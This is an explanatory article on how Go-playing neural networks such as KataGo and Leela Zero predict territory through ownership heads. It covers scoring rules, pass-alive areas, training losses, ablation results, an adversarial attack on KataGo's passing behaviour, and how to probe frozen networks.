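# Ownership heads as tests of what Go networks know about territory in the endgame

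## Go scoring and the networks that play it

An ownership head is a small output layer in a neural network that plays Go. For every point on the board, it predicts which player will hold that point when the game ends. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, includes an ownership head, and analysis software shows its output as shading over the board. Researchers can also add an ownership head to a network that was trained without one, to test whether the network already represents territory, meaning the area each side controls. Go suits this kind of test because the rules assign each point to Black, White or neither at the end of the game, so researchers can check the predictions.

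### Stones, groups and life

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, which makes 361 points. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures it and takes the stones off the board. Players use the looser term *group* for one or more chains that will survive or be captured together.

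In some positions, the two players could take turns capturing a single stone forever. Go players call this a *ko*, and the ko rule stops the cycle by forbidding a move that repeats an earlier position. A player who wants to recapture has to play somewhere else first, preferably with a threat that the opponent must answer. A fight in one corner can therefore depend on stones on the far side of the board.

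An *eye* is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. If a group has only one eye, the opponent can surround the group and then play into the eye to take its last liberty. A group with two separate eyes is alive, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. A group that cannot make two eyes, connect to a living group or capture its attackers is dead, even though its stones may stay on the board until the end of the game.

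In *seki*, or mutual life, two opposing groups share liberties, and whichever side fills one exposes its own stones to capture. Both sides therefore leave the position alone, and both groups survive even if they lack two eyes. The shared liberties are neutral points, which border both colours and belong to neither player. Neutral points also occur along ordinary borders, in gaps that neither player has filled.

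A player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensation called *komi*, typically 7.5 points, with the half point to prevent ties.

### Counting a finished board

Area scoring gives a player one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point they surround. The Tromp-Taylor rules, a compact formal version by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, define "surround" exactly. An empty point counts for Black if the only stones that can be reached from it, moving along the lines through empty points, are black. It counts for White if they are all white, and for neither player if both colours can be reached.

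Under these rules, any stone on the board after the second pass counts as alive, so a player who wants the points for killing a group has to capture it first. This is tedious for people, but it lets a computer score the game without having to determine which stones are dead.

Club players take a shortcut: after both have passed, they agree which stones are dead, remove them and count what remains. If they disagree, they can play on until the status of the stones is clear. Japanese and Korean rules count empty points and prisoners instead of living stones, but the margin is usually within a point or so of the area score.

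The small board below shows how much the treatment of dead stones can matter. X is a black stone, O is a white stone, and a dot is an empty point.

```
    A B C D E
5   . X O . X
4   . X O . .
3   X X O O O
2   . X O . .
1   . X O O .
```

The black stone at E5 is dead. White can capture it by playing at D5 and E4, and any stones Black adds in that corner would also run out of liberties. Suppose both players pass without White capturing it.

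| Points | Tromp-Taylor, board as it stands | Players agree E5 is dead |
|---|---|---|
| A3 and B1 to B5 (black stones) | 6 to Black | 6 to Black |
| A1, A2, A4, A5 (empty) | 4 to Black | 4 to Black |
| C1 to C5, D1, D3, E3 (white stones) | 8 to White | 8 to White |
| D2, E1, E2 (empty) | 3 to White | 3 to White |
| D4, D5, E4 (empty) | nobody's | 3 to White |
| E5 (dead black stone) | 1 to Black | 1 to White |
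| Total before komi | Black 11, White 11 | Black 10, White 15 |

A single dead black stone turns White's five-point win into a tie. The stone scores a point for Black, and the three empty points beside it count for neither player because they now touch both colours. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, a competent White would play D5 and E4 before passing, which removes the stone and leaves White with ten stones and five surrounded points, again a total of 15. The extra moves don't lower White's score, since under area scoring a stone inside one's own area is worth the same as the empty point it replaces.

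The correct prediction for an ownership head at E5 depends on how its training games end. The label is Black if the dead stone is still there when play stops and the board is counted as it stands, but White if the players or the scoring program remove the stone before counting.

### The endgame and pass-alive areas

The endgame is the last phase of play, when the large groups are alive or dead and the players are fixing the exact borders between them. Most of the board is settled by then because earlier fighting decides points in blocks. Once a group has two eyes, its owner keeps its stones and the space it encloses, and once a group is clearly dead, the opponent gets the whole area. Some of the remaining boundary moves are worth several points, and the last ones are worth one point or nothing. Late in a game, it is therefore easy to predict who will own most of the board, and the hard cases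 are points on the borders and in groups that could still live or die.

"Settled" normally assumes that both players will answer threats. Under a stricter standard, a group is *pass-alive* if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed every turn. In 1976 David Benson published an algorithm that proves this without searching move sequences. It starts with all of one player's chains and the regions they enclose. A region supports a chain if every empty point in the region is a liberty of that chain. The algorithm discards any chain with fewer than two supporting regions, then any region that borders a discarded chain, and repeats until there is nothing left to discard. The remaining chains are pass-alive.

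Both players pass this test on the small board. White's eight stones form one chain, with one supporting region at D2, E1 and E2 and another in the corner around the dead stone. Black's main chain has one region at A1 and A2 and another at A4 and A5, separated by the stone at A3. Without that stone, Black would have a single enclosed region and would fail the test. Black would still be alive in the ordinary sense, since five empty points in a row leave room to make two eyes after any white attack. But if Black never replied, White could fill the column and capture everything.

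KataGo's training uses this proof. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes the program's self-play games as following Tromp-Taylor rules, with the main change that players need not capture dead stones inside pass-alive territory. Under this change, White could pass on the small board and still receive the corner. The exemption does not cover dead stones elsewhere, in areas that are safe only if the area's owner answers the opponent's moves.

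### AlphaZero-style programs

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the top professionals, by four games to one. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) describes it as assembled from fairly standard pieces. AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and learned without human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Programs of this type combine a neural network with a tree search and improve by playing themselves.

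The network takes in a stack of board-shaped grids of numbers that encode the position. Its main body, the *trunk*, turns them into internal features. In the classic design, the trunk consists of convolutional layers, which compute new numbers for each point from the numbers at that point and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Each layer outputs another stack of grids, called *channels*, whose numbers are the network's *activations*. Layers are usually grouped into residual blocks, which add their result to their input instead of replacing it.

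Convolutions usually carry information outwards one point per layer. With two layers per block, six blocks carry it about a dozen points, but a full board is eighteen steps across. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained models, warns that one six-block network has too few layers to cover the whole board at once and may be unusually weak with very large groups. Adding layers is one remedy. KataGo also uses global pooling, in which some layers compute the average and maximum of a channel over the whole board and feed the results back to every point.

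The trunk's features go to several *heads*, each a small set of layers that produces one kind of prediction. The *policy head* gives a probability for every possible move, including a pass. The *value head* predicts who will win. Both heads use the trunk's features instead of each processing the board from scratch.

The program does not simply play the policy head's favourite move. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each pass starts at the root and works down, and at every step the search picks the move *m* with the highest value of

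$$Q(m) + k\,P(m)\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+n(m)}$$

Here *Q(m)* is the average evaluation of the positions examined after move *m*, *P(m)* is the move's probability from the policy head, and *n(m)* is the number of times the search has already tried the move. *T* is the total number of tries for all the moves available at that step, and the constant *k*, 1.1 in KataGo's original settings, controls how much the search explores. The search tries moves with a high policy probability early, but the second term shrinks as a move's tries accumulate, so further tries depend increasingly on its average evaluation. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position, runs the network on it and includes the result in the averages above. *Visits* are the number of positions a search examines before the program moves or reports an evaluation. AlphaZero used 800 per move in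 self-play.

Self-play supplies the training data. The program plays both sides of a game, recording the positions, how the search divided its visits among the moves, and who won. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a loss. The basic form that Wu gives for it amounts to

$$\text{loss} = -a\log v \;-\; \sum_m s(m)\log P(m) \;+\; b\sum_i w_i^2$$

In the first term, *v* is the probability that the value head gave to the actual result, so the loss grows when that probability is low. The second term penalises the policy head's probabilities *P(m)* for differing from *s(m)*, the distribution of moves that the search produced. The last term discourages large weights *w*, and the constants *a* and *b* balance the terms. The improved network guides the next round of games, whose searches provide better targets for further training.

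This loss has no term for territory. The final score determines the winner, but the network receives only the winner, which is one bit for a whole game and does not show which part of the board decided it. If a network with only these two heads represents who owns individual points, it does so because that helped it predict moves and results.

### Leela Zero and KataGo

Leela Zero is a public reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero that ran on volunteers' computers until 2021. Its largest network has 40 residual blocks of 256 channels and about 47 million parameters. The input consists of 18 grids of zeros and ones. Eight show the current player's stones at the last eight time steps, eight show the opponent's, and two indicate whose turn it is. The policy head outputs 362 numbers, one for each point and one for passing, and the value head outputs a single number between −1 and +1. Leela Zero has no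 ownership output. Its input also doesn't list liberties, eyes or safe areas, so the network must have learned any information about them that its trunk contains. This makes it better suited to testing what a network learns about territory than a program whose designers supplied such features.

KataGo began as David Wu's project at the trading firm Jane Street. It keeps the general AlphaZero design but adds Go-specific inputs, such as liberty counts, and training targets, including the ownership head. It also trains on varying rules and board sizes, whereas Leela Zero handles one board size and one komi. The run in Wu's paper took 19 days on at most 28 GPUs and produced about 4.2 million games. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with roughly a fiftieth of the computation. A longer run between December 2019 and June 2020 became, according to the project's history,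 significantly stronger than Leela Zero's best official 40-block networks. Husna and Müller (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, call KataGo the strongest open-source Go program derived from AlphaZero.

The current run started in November 2020 and has produced more than 106 million training games. In 2026 it adopted a new architecture, the transformer. The KataGo training site dates the first official release with transformer support to 29 July, and the first transformers joined the main run on 25 August. Within one layer, a transformer can use information from the whole board at each point, so it does not need many small steps to connect distant areas. The strongest confidently rated network is now a transformer, kata1-tf3-b11c768. Transformers may become stronger still, since the developers reported in September that training problems were probably holding them back. The ratings come only from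 games between these networks at equal visits, a condition that favours large, slow networks over small, fast ones.

The best recent evidence of how KataGo performs against people is a match in July 2026, shortly before the transformer release, in which Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap. Shin lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credited the result to a territorial strategy that avoided fighting. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) valued the handicap at about 17 points and reported that KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin's margin in the deciding game was smaller than the value of the handicap, so the match gives no reason to think that a human could beat KataGo on even terms.

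### Probes

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's activations while the network stays frozen. A simple probe for territory could take the 256 numbers that Leela Zero's trunk computes at one board point and combine them in a weighted sum. Training would adjust the weights until the sum was near +1 where the player to move ends up owning the point, and near −1 where the opponent does. Neubauer (2024) built a separate model of similar form that takes KataGo's trunk features as input, but its purpose was to estimate how strong human players are, not to examine KataGo. If a probe predicts well on games outside its training set, the activations carry information about the property in a form that a small model can extract. Testing whether the network uses that information to choose its moves requires a different kind of experiment.

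## Ownership as a training target and KataGo's head

Training an ownership head requires a label for every point of every training position. KataGo gets these labels by playing its self-play games to the end and scoring the final board, which assigns each point to Black, to White or to both equally. It normally labels every position it records from a game with that game's final board, so the positions after 20 and 220 moves get the same labels, although most of the board was still open at move 20.

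Wu's label for each point and player is 1 if the player owns the point at the end of the game, 0 if the opponent owns it, and 0.5 if they share it.

### What "owner" means

The ownership label records who held a point when one particular game stopped, under the scoring rule used. But people who look at an ownership map often want to know who would hold the point if both sides played perfectly from there, or which owner two players would agree on if they stopped and discussed it.

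These answers are usually the same, but they differ after a small change to the board in the previous section. Black no longer has a stone at A3, and White has just played at A1, so it is Black's turn.

```
    A B C D E
5   . X O . X
4   . X O . .
3   . X O O O
2   . X O . .
1   O X O O .
```

The white stone is dead. Black can capture it by playing A2, and Black's group would survive even if Black ignored the stone and White added another. Two club players would pass here, remove the stone and count ten points for Black. Under KataGo's self-play rules, two passes here give a different result, because Black's area isn't pass-alive without the stone at A3. The stone at A1 therefore counts for White, and the four empty points above it touch both colours.

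| Points | Label if both players pass now | Perfect play | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (dead white stone) | White | Black | Black |
| A2 to A5 (empty) | shared | Black | Black |
| E5 (dead black stone) | White | White | White |
| D4, D5, E4 (empty) | White | White | White |

Black gets 5 points instead of 10, and White gets 16 instead of 15. The corner around E5 causes no trouble because White's group is pass-alive.

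The definitions mostly agree on seki. The shared liberties stay empty and get a label of 0.5 for each player, while the stones around them count for their own side. The definitions differ on eyes inside a seki, which score under area rules but not under Japanese rules.

Ordinary neutral points on a border belong to neither player under Japanese rules, and players might leave them empty. Under area scoring, each one is worth a point to whoever fills it, so players usually fill them all. Wu notes that one player or the other usually owns every point in a finished game. The label for a neutral point then depends on whose turn it was when the players reached it.

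Perfect play doesn't always determine an owner either. Suppose two identical gaps remain, each worth one point. Black can fill either one without losing anything, and White then fills the other, so perfect play determines the final score but not who owns which gap.

### An attack that made KataGo pass too soon

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, produced the situation at A1 on a full board, against a strong opponent. They trained an adversary program by having it play KataGo repeatedly. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Training took 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of the computation used to train the KataGo network it faced.

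The adversary won 99.9% of its games against that network when KataGo played without search, following only its policy head. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. The adversary plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. In the game they show, the adversary takes one corner, where KataGo has no stones, and leaves stones in the territory that KataGo has surrounded elsewhere. KataGo passes, then the adversary passes, and the game ends. The adversary's corner counts in full, while KataGo gets no points for the empty territory that the adversary's stones also touch.

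A human might well have passed in the same position, considering the game won, so some people suggested that KataGo had lost only because it was playing by human conventions. Wang and colleagues reject this explanation. KataGo has optional features for play against people, including a setting that encourages it to pass when the game seems nearly over and the ability to propose which stones are dead on online servers, but they had switched these off. They had also configured KataGo for the modified Tromp-Taylor rules, which were at least as common in its training games as any other rule set. The early pass was therefore a mistake under the rules KataGo was playing.

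An ownership head could defensibly give either of two answers for such a game. Just before KataGo passes, a map that assigns the disputed territory to KataGo matches both the result of perfect play and what two people would agree on. If the game then ends with two passes, the same map doesn't match the recorded label. This conflict should be rare in ordinary self-play, because strong players capture dead stones before passing if leaving them would lose points. The adversary won by steering the game towards positions in which KataGo failed to do this.

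Search removes much of the weakness. The same adversary won 88% of its games against KataGo at 8 visits when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15% when it modelled KataGo by the policy head alone. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that KataGo could pass only when it had no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. The rule stopped the trick and weakened the program only slightly, as the modified version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original at 2,048 visits. A new adversary, trained against the modified version, found an unrelated weakness involving large ring-shaped groups. KataGo's developers have since added a search setting, introduced in version 1.16.0, that makes the program examine both passing and playing on when a pass would end the game, according to the release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026).

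The rule set affects ownership predictions in ways beyond the treatment of dead stones. In 2019 KataGo did not yet support Japanese rules because they are hard to formalise for self-play, according to the Jane Street blog. People can agree which stones are dead, but a program needs a procedure that always produces an answer. KataGo 1.3 added Japanese-like rules and stone-counting rules, among other combinations. The same stones can therefore require different predictions under different rules, and the network receives the current rules as part of its input. KataGo's notes on its methods report that evaluations under Japanese and Chinese rules went wrong in rare seki positions. The developers suspected batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations using averages over many positions and can mishandle features that seldom occur. The problem diminished in later runs without batch normalisation,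 though the developers did not test the cause in detail.

### Earlier ownership predictors

Researchers trained Go networks to predict points separately long before KataGo. In 1994 Nicol Schraudolph, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski trained small networks on 9×9 Go to predict the fate of every point instead of a single result for the game. They used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the prediction for one position towards the prediction for the next, with the finished board as the last target. Within 3,000 games, a network with fewer than 500 weights learned to beat a commercial program set to a low level while looking only one move ahead. Markus Enzenberger's program NeuroGo, developed from the mid-1990s, also combined self-play with a separate learning signal for each point.

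Monte Carlo programs of the 2000s obtained ownership maps without a trained network. They finished the game many times with random or nearly random moves and counted how often each side ended up with each point. If Black held a point in 900 of 1,000 playouts, Black's ownership of that point was 90%. The accuracy of the estimate depended on the quality of the moves. Random players often fail to kill a dead group, so the counts could make the group's survival look uncertain.

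*Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, published in 2018 by Ti-Rong Wu, I-Chen Wu and colleagues, who built the program CGI, is closer to KataGo. Their network predicts the chance of winning at many values of komi at once. Together these predictions show how likely different final scores are. For example, if Black wins 60% of the time when giving 5.5 points and 50% when giving 6.5, Black's margin on the board is exactly 6 in about a tenth of games. David Wu credits this work with exploring targets similar to KataGo's in supervised learning, where a network learns from existing games. The extra targets reduced the squared error in predicting the results of human games and made CGI slightly stronger. As far as David Wu knew, KataGo was the first publicly described program to apply such targets to self-play.

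### From the trunk to one number per point

KataGo's ownership head is part of its value head. In the largest network from Wu's paper, the trunk produces 256 channels, so each board point has 256 numbers. The calculation from there is short:

1. A 1×1 convolution turns the 256 channels into 48. Unlike the 3×3 convolutions in the trunk, it uses no neighbouring points: each of the 48 numbers at a point is a weighted combination of the 256 numbers at that same point. The rest of the value head uses these 48 channels too, averaging them over the whole board to predict the winner and the score.
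2. Another 1×1 convolution combines the 48 numbers at each point into one.
3. The function tanh squeezes this number into the range from −1 to +1. A sum of 1.1, for example, becomes 0.80.

The result is +1 where the player to move is sure to own the point and −1 where the opponent is. Software that displays Black's territory must reverse the signs on White's turn.

The first convolution's 256 × 48 = 12,288 weights are shared with the other value outputs. Only the 48 weights in the second convolution are used solely for ownership, and the same 48 apply at every point of the board. The head never combines information from different points, so it cannot trace a chain of stones, count its liberties or check for a second eye. If it predicts that the black stone at E5 belongs to White, the trunk must already have computed the relevant information about the surrounding group and encoded it in the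 numbers at E5.

### The loss, with numbers

To compare the head's output *y* with the label, training converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

$$q = \frac{1+y}{2}$$

An output of 0.8 gives *q* = 0.9. If the players cannot share the point, *q* is the probability that the player to move will own it. Otherwise, *q* is that probability plus half the probability that they will share it.

For a board *b* points wide, with *t* standing for the label of the player to move (1, 0.5 or 0), the ownership loss is

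$$L_{\text{own}} = -\frac{1.5}{b^2}\sum_{\text{points}}\left[\,t\log q+(1-t)\log(1-q)\,\right]$$

On a 19×19 board the factor in front is 1.5/361, or about 0.0042. Suppose the head outputs 0.8 at some point, so *q* is 0.9. The cost depends on how the game ends:

| Final owner of the point | Loss before weighting | Contribution on a 19×19 board |
|---|---|---|
| Player to move | −log 0.9 = 0.105 | 0.0004 |
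| Shared | half of each = 1.204 | 0.0050 |
| Opponent | −log 0.1 = 2.303 | 0.0096 |

A wrong prediction gives about 22 times the loss of a right one. A shared point gives a loss of at least log 2, or 0.693, which is the loss at the ideal output of 0. A board with a large seki therefore has a higher minimum loss than one without.

Dividing by *b*² cancels the number of points, so the term equals 1.5 times the average loss per point on any size of board. The loss for predicting the winner has the same factor of 1.5, but the average loss per point is often small because many points are easy to predict. Wu mostly guessed the weights for the extra targets, aiming for typical losses and gradients around ten to forty per cent as large as those of the main policy and value outputs, and did not tune them carefully afterwards.

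The loss also determines what the head learns to output when the future is uncertain. If many games continue from the same position, and the player to move gets a given point in 70% of them while the opponent gets it in the rest, the average loss is lowest when *q* is 0.7, which corresponds to an output of 0.4. An output of 0 can therefore come either from a point that will certainly be shared or from one that each player gets half the time.

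Those averages are over games between copies of KataGo, so they reflect the program's habits at that stage of training. Wu, who posts online as lightvector, published a clear early example in *Predicted ownership heatmaps* (lightvector, 2019), which shows a 15-block network's maps of common corner openings. Around a black stone on the 3-4 point, the map gave Black most of the corner but showed White as the likely owner of one nearby empty point. The network favoured an approach move there, so in self-play White often ended up with a living stone on that point. If the program's opening preferences had changed, the map would have changed too, even with the same stones on the board.

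### How KataGo finishes its games

AlphaZero-style programs often resign lost games in self-play to save time. A resigned game has a winner but no settled board, so it has no reliable ownership label. KataGo does not resign in self-play. When the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns in a row, KataGo keeps playing but speeds up by reducing the number of visits per move.

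KataGo also keeps fewer of these late positions. It records a position with 100% probability when the loser's chance of winning is 5%, with 28% probability when that chance is 1%, and with a probability approaching 10% as the chance goes to zero. Endgames of one-sided games therefore appear in the training data less often than their length would suggest. In 2.5% of positions, KataGo also tries an alternative move without playing that branch to the end. It uses these branches to train the policy and the prediction of the winner, but leaves ownership out of the loss because there is no final board to score.

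KataGo's search also differs from AlphaZero's by giving some value to the margin as well as the win, which affects the quality of endgame labels. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning gains nothing by defending a three-point border when it is twenty points ahead. When it is far behind, according to the Jane Street post, it can no longer play sensibly. If such games supplied the labels, points would change hands for reasons unrelated to good endgame play. When the margin counts, both sides still benefit from fighting over small borders after the result is clear. This should bring the recorded owner closer to the owner under good play, although Wu introduced the score term to help with human game analysis and handicap games, not to improve the ownership labels.

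### Why separate points help training

The ownership target is meant to help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a prediction caused an error. Suppose the player to move loses because a corner that looked safe turns out to be dead. The result alone does not identify that corner, so the network would need many more games to separate this cause from others.

The value head averages each of its 48 channels over the board before predicting the winner, and every point contributes equally to an average. When training works backwards from an error in the predicted winner, the correction that comes out of the averages is therefore the same at every point, whether in the dead corner or far from it.

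The ownership loss produces a different correction at each point. For the number that enters the tanh function, the gradient works out, apart from the constant weight, to

$$y - s$$

where *s* is +1 if the player to move ended up with the point, −1 if the opponent did and 0 if they shared it. If the head output 0.8 throughout the corner and the opponent captured it, the error there is 0.8 − (−1) = 1.8 at every point. At a settled point elsewhere, where the head output 0.98 and the player kept the point, it is −0.02. The large corrections fall on the features of the corner that the network misjudged.

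Wu suggests more generally that when an outcome is a sum or a logical combination of smaller events, also predicting those events is likely to help. Wang and colleagues relied on the same effect when building their adversary. It began with random weights and lost almost every game at first, so the results alone gave it little to learn from, but KataGo's additional targets let it learn from games it lost.

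### What happened without the targets

Wu measured the value of each technique in KataGo with ablations, repeating roughly the first two days of training with one technique removed at a time. He then calculated Elo ratings for networks from all the runs from about 147,000 games between them. The table compares the runs after equal amounts of self-play computation. The last column shows how much more training each run took to reach its rating than the full version did.

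| Technique removed | Elo | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | 1.00× |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65× |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and passing optimisations | 1168 | 1.55× |
| Varying the amount of search between moves | 1242 | 1.37× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30× |
| Forced exploration with corrected policy targets | 1276 | 1.25× |

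Removing the ownership and score targets had the largest effect in the table, a gap of 190 Elo points, which means that the stronger side should win about three games in four. Wu appears to have trained one network series for each condition, and training the same design twice never gives quite the same strength. In lightvector's public collection of earlier experiments, two identical training runs differed by 19 Elo points at 100 playouts and by 2 at 400. Those networks learned from existing games, so the figures do not carry over directly, but 190 points is far larger than either.

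The full version was still ahead when the runs reached roughly the strength of human professionals. If the targets had only taught basic facts about territory sooner, the other run should have caught up once it had learned them too.

The experiment does not show what ownership contributes by itself, because Wu removed the ownership and score targets together. The score target trains the network to predict a probability for each possible final margin. One loss term rewards probability placed on the exact margin, and another penalises predictions more the further they are from it. A margin is more informative than a win or a loss, so the score target could have produced some of the gain without the ownership target. Separating their effects would take two more runs, one with only ownership and one with only score. If the argument about credit assignment is right, ownership should matter more,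 since the score does not indicate where an error occurred, but the published ratings cannot confirm this.

### Changes since the original design

Unlike the networks in the paper, KataGo's networks from version 1.12 onwards are trained with two ownership heads. One full set of heads reads the trunk through a final batch normalisation layer, and an independent copy of the set reads it without that layer. Both sets have the same losses, but the normalised set gets 80% of the weight, so most of the training signal that reaches the trunk, including the ownership signal, comes from that set. The other set, with 20%, supplies the predictions when KataGo plays or analyses a game, so users never see the normalised head's ownership maps. This arrangement makes training more stable without complicating the finished program.

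As far as the release notes show, other changes have not affected ownership. Version 1.13 improved the heads for the policy and for estimating the network's own errors, and version 1.16 added two channels to the policy head. The new transformers replace the convolutional trunk, and KataGo's training site still lists territory prediction as one of the program's abilities. The announcements do not describe the transformers' heads layer by layer, so the exact arithmetic above is certain only for the networks in Wu's paper.

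### Why a joint head is weak evidence

KataGo's accurate-looking ownership maps do not prove that a network which learns Go comes to understand territory. Its ownership head is trained together with the trunk, so each ownership error changes both. In the 20-block network, 48 weights serve ownership alone, while the trunk has more than 20 million. Training has adjusted the trunk's weights partly to make ownership easy to compute with those 48. KataGo also receives pass-alive areas as an input, which gives it the easiest parts of the map directly.

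An accurate map from this head shows that a network can learn to predict ownership when trained to, but not whether the trunk would have developed the same information from moves and results alone.

In experiments that preceded KataGo, lightvector found that what networks learned about ladders depended on their training target. A ladder is a chase across the board in which the attacker threatens capture on every move, and a single distant stone can decide whether it works. Networks with only three or four residual blocks learned to recognise ladders about ten spaces long when they were trained to mark the doomed stones. Networks trained only to predict human moves did not, even after lightvector added a block designed to carry information along diagonals. This is probably because good players seldom start ladders that fail, so their moves contain few examples of how working and failing ladders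 differ. Anyone who tested only the networks trained to mark ladders would have overestimated what networks learn from move prediction.

Territory seems easier to pick up without direct training. In the same collection, lightvector examined 16 channels in a network that had learned only to predict the next move in human games. One was active in areas controlled by the player to move, and another in areas controlled by the opponent. A third responded to unfinished borders and turned negative in settled territory. An image from a later network shows a rough map of the whole board that correctly marks a white group as dead. A comment under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* links to these images and stresses that the network was never given a score or result in training.

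This is better evidence of spontaneous learning than any map from KataGo's own head, because the network was not trained to predict territory. It is also much less precise. The images are a few examples that lightvector picked by eye, and there is no count of how many points the channels get right across a set of games. A proper measurement needs a trunk that was never trained on ownership, such as Leela Zero's, and an ownership head trained on its output while the trunk stays frozen.

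## Attaching an ownership head to a finished network

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that attaches an ownership head to the frozen trunk of Leela Zero or any other Go network. Researchers have tried most parts of the procedure separately, in work on Go, other board games and language.

### The closest experiments

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) trained linear probes on every layer of two frozen Go networks. One was ELF OpenGo, and the other had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played like a good club player. The positions came from about 9,500 games that volunteers had annotated for learners. Some probes predicted whether the comment on a position contained a particular Go term, such as "ko" or "eye". Others predicted whether a pattern was on the board according to a simple rule,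 such as counting four stones of one colour in a row as a wall.

Tomlin and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a position with the feature above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Patterns averaged 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, and were easiest to read from early layers. Go terms averaged only 0.68 and 0.70, largely because comments are noisy, as reviewers often leave out what both players can already see. The terms were easiest to read from later layers. Ownership has an exact label, like the patterns, but no simple rule derives it from the stones, so it might also be easiest to read from later layers. None of the probes tested ownership. The nearest term, "point", scored 0.59 and 0.61, and it can mean either a place on the board or a unit of score.

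*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) includes ownership maps made by playing out positions with Leela Zero, without an ownership head. Leela Zero played each of 50 positions to the end 200 times, at 20 visits a move, and each map is the average of the final boards for one position. On empty points, the correlation between these maps and those of KataGo's joint head was mostly between 0.70 and 0.98, so Leela Zero's play leads to roughly the territory that KataGo predicts. The averages depend on search and on all the moves played after the starting position, so they can't show whether the trunk's activations for that position already contain the map.

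### Positions and labels

When the trunk is frozen, training changes only the head's weights. The running averages in any batch normalisation layers also have to stay fixed, since some software updates them by default, which would make the trunk's output drift. A frozen trunk always gives the same output for the same position, so researchers can compute the activations once and store them. With 256 channels, each layer produces 256 × 361 = 92,416 numbers per position. At two bytes per number, 10,000 positions take up about 1.8 gigabytes for one layer, or about 74 gigabytes for one layer from each of the 40 blocks in Leela Zero's largest network.

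Positions from real games are the safest choice because Leela Zero's input includes the last eight board states. They should be late enough that ownership depends mostly on the stones already there, but early enough that dead stones remain on the board.

Each position also needs a finished game to supply its labels. *Using CNN for Go (Weiqi/Baduk) board evaluation with tensorflow*, a hobby project that began in 2015, trained a network from scratch on about 15,000 professional games to predict final owners. It used an older program, GNU Go, to remove the dead stones and left out every game that ended in resignation. The developer warned that leaving these games out probably biased the network, because large groups survive more often and scores are closer in games played to the end.

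A strong program could instead play the resigned games to the end. KataGo suits this better than Leela Zero because KataGo plays for the score margin as well as the win. The program that finishes the games can be different from the one whose trunk is being tested.

Playing each position to the end several times shows which points are in doubt. With 200 games per position, the share of games in which Black gets a given point has a standard error of at most √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, but 10,000 positions would require two million games. Playing only a few games per position would take much less computation and would still separate most settled points from contested ones.

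The labels should say whether the player to move gets a point, as KataGo's do, not whether Black gets it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of Othello moves, encodes each square as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. With labels in that form, linear probes reached high accuracy by the fourth layer. Under such an encoding, the numbers for a black disc change every turn, so a weighted sum for detecting black has to account for whose turn it is. Leela Zero's input also distinguishes stones by whether they belong to the player to move.

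### Training and testing

The smallest useful head computes, at each point,

$$y=\tanh\left(c+\sum_{k=1}^{256}w_k a_k\right)$$

where *a*ₖ is the activation of channel *k* at that point, and training sets the weights *w*ₖ and the constant *c*. It can use the same loss as KataGo's joint head. With a single layer, this amounts to logistic regression, which has no misleading local minima. Two researchers with the same data should therefore get practically the same predictions, whatever weights they start from.

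The test set should consist of whole games that were not used to train the head. If position 200 of a game were in the training set and position 202 in the test set, the head would be tested on nearly the same board it was trained on, with exactly the same final owners. Even with separate games, the 361 points of a board are not independent, because a single misjudged group can produce ten or twenty errors. Estimates of uncertainty should therefore treat games or groups as the units.

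Checking the worst errors is also useful. In a notebook from the hobby project, 60 test positions after move 200 had fewer than 70% of points correct. The notebook lists ten of them, with between 48% and 58% correct, and their numbering places each one at the end of a game's records. Hard endgames are unlikely to fall so regularly at the boundaries between games, so the code probably paired some boards with the wrong game or move number.

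Researchers would then repeat the training after every block. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) did this for chess concepts across the 18 layers of a transformer with 270 million parameters. In Leela Zero, the results should depend on distance, because each block carries information at most two points further. After the fourth block, a head that reads one point cannot use information about a stone ten points away. If it still seemed to get such cases right, it would have to be using some other clue. Researchers should use separate validation games to choose the best layer, since the highest of 41 scores on the test games would be partly luck.

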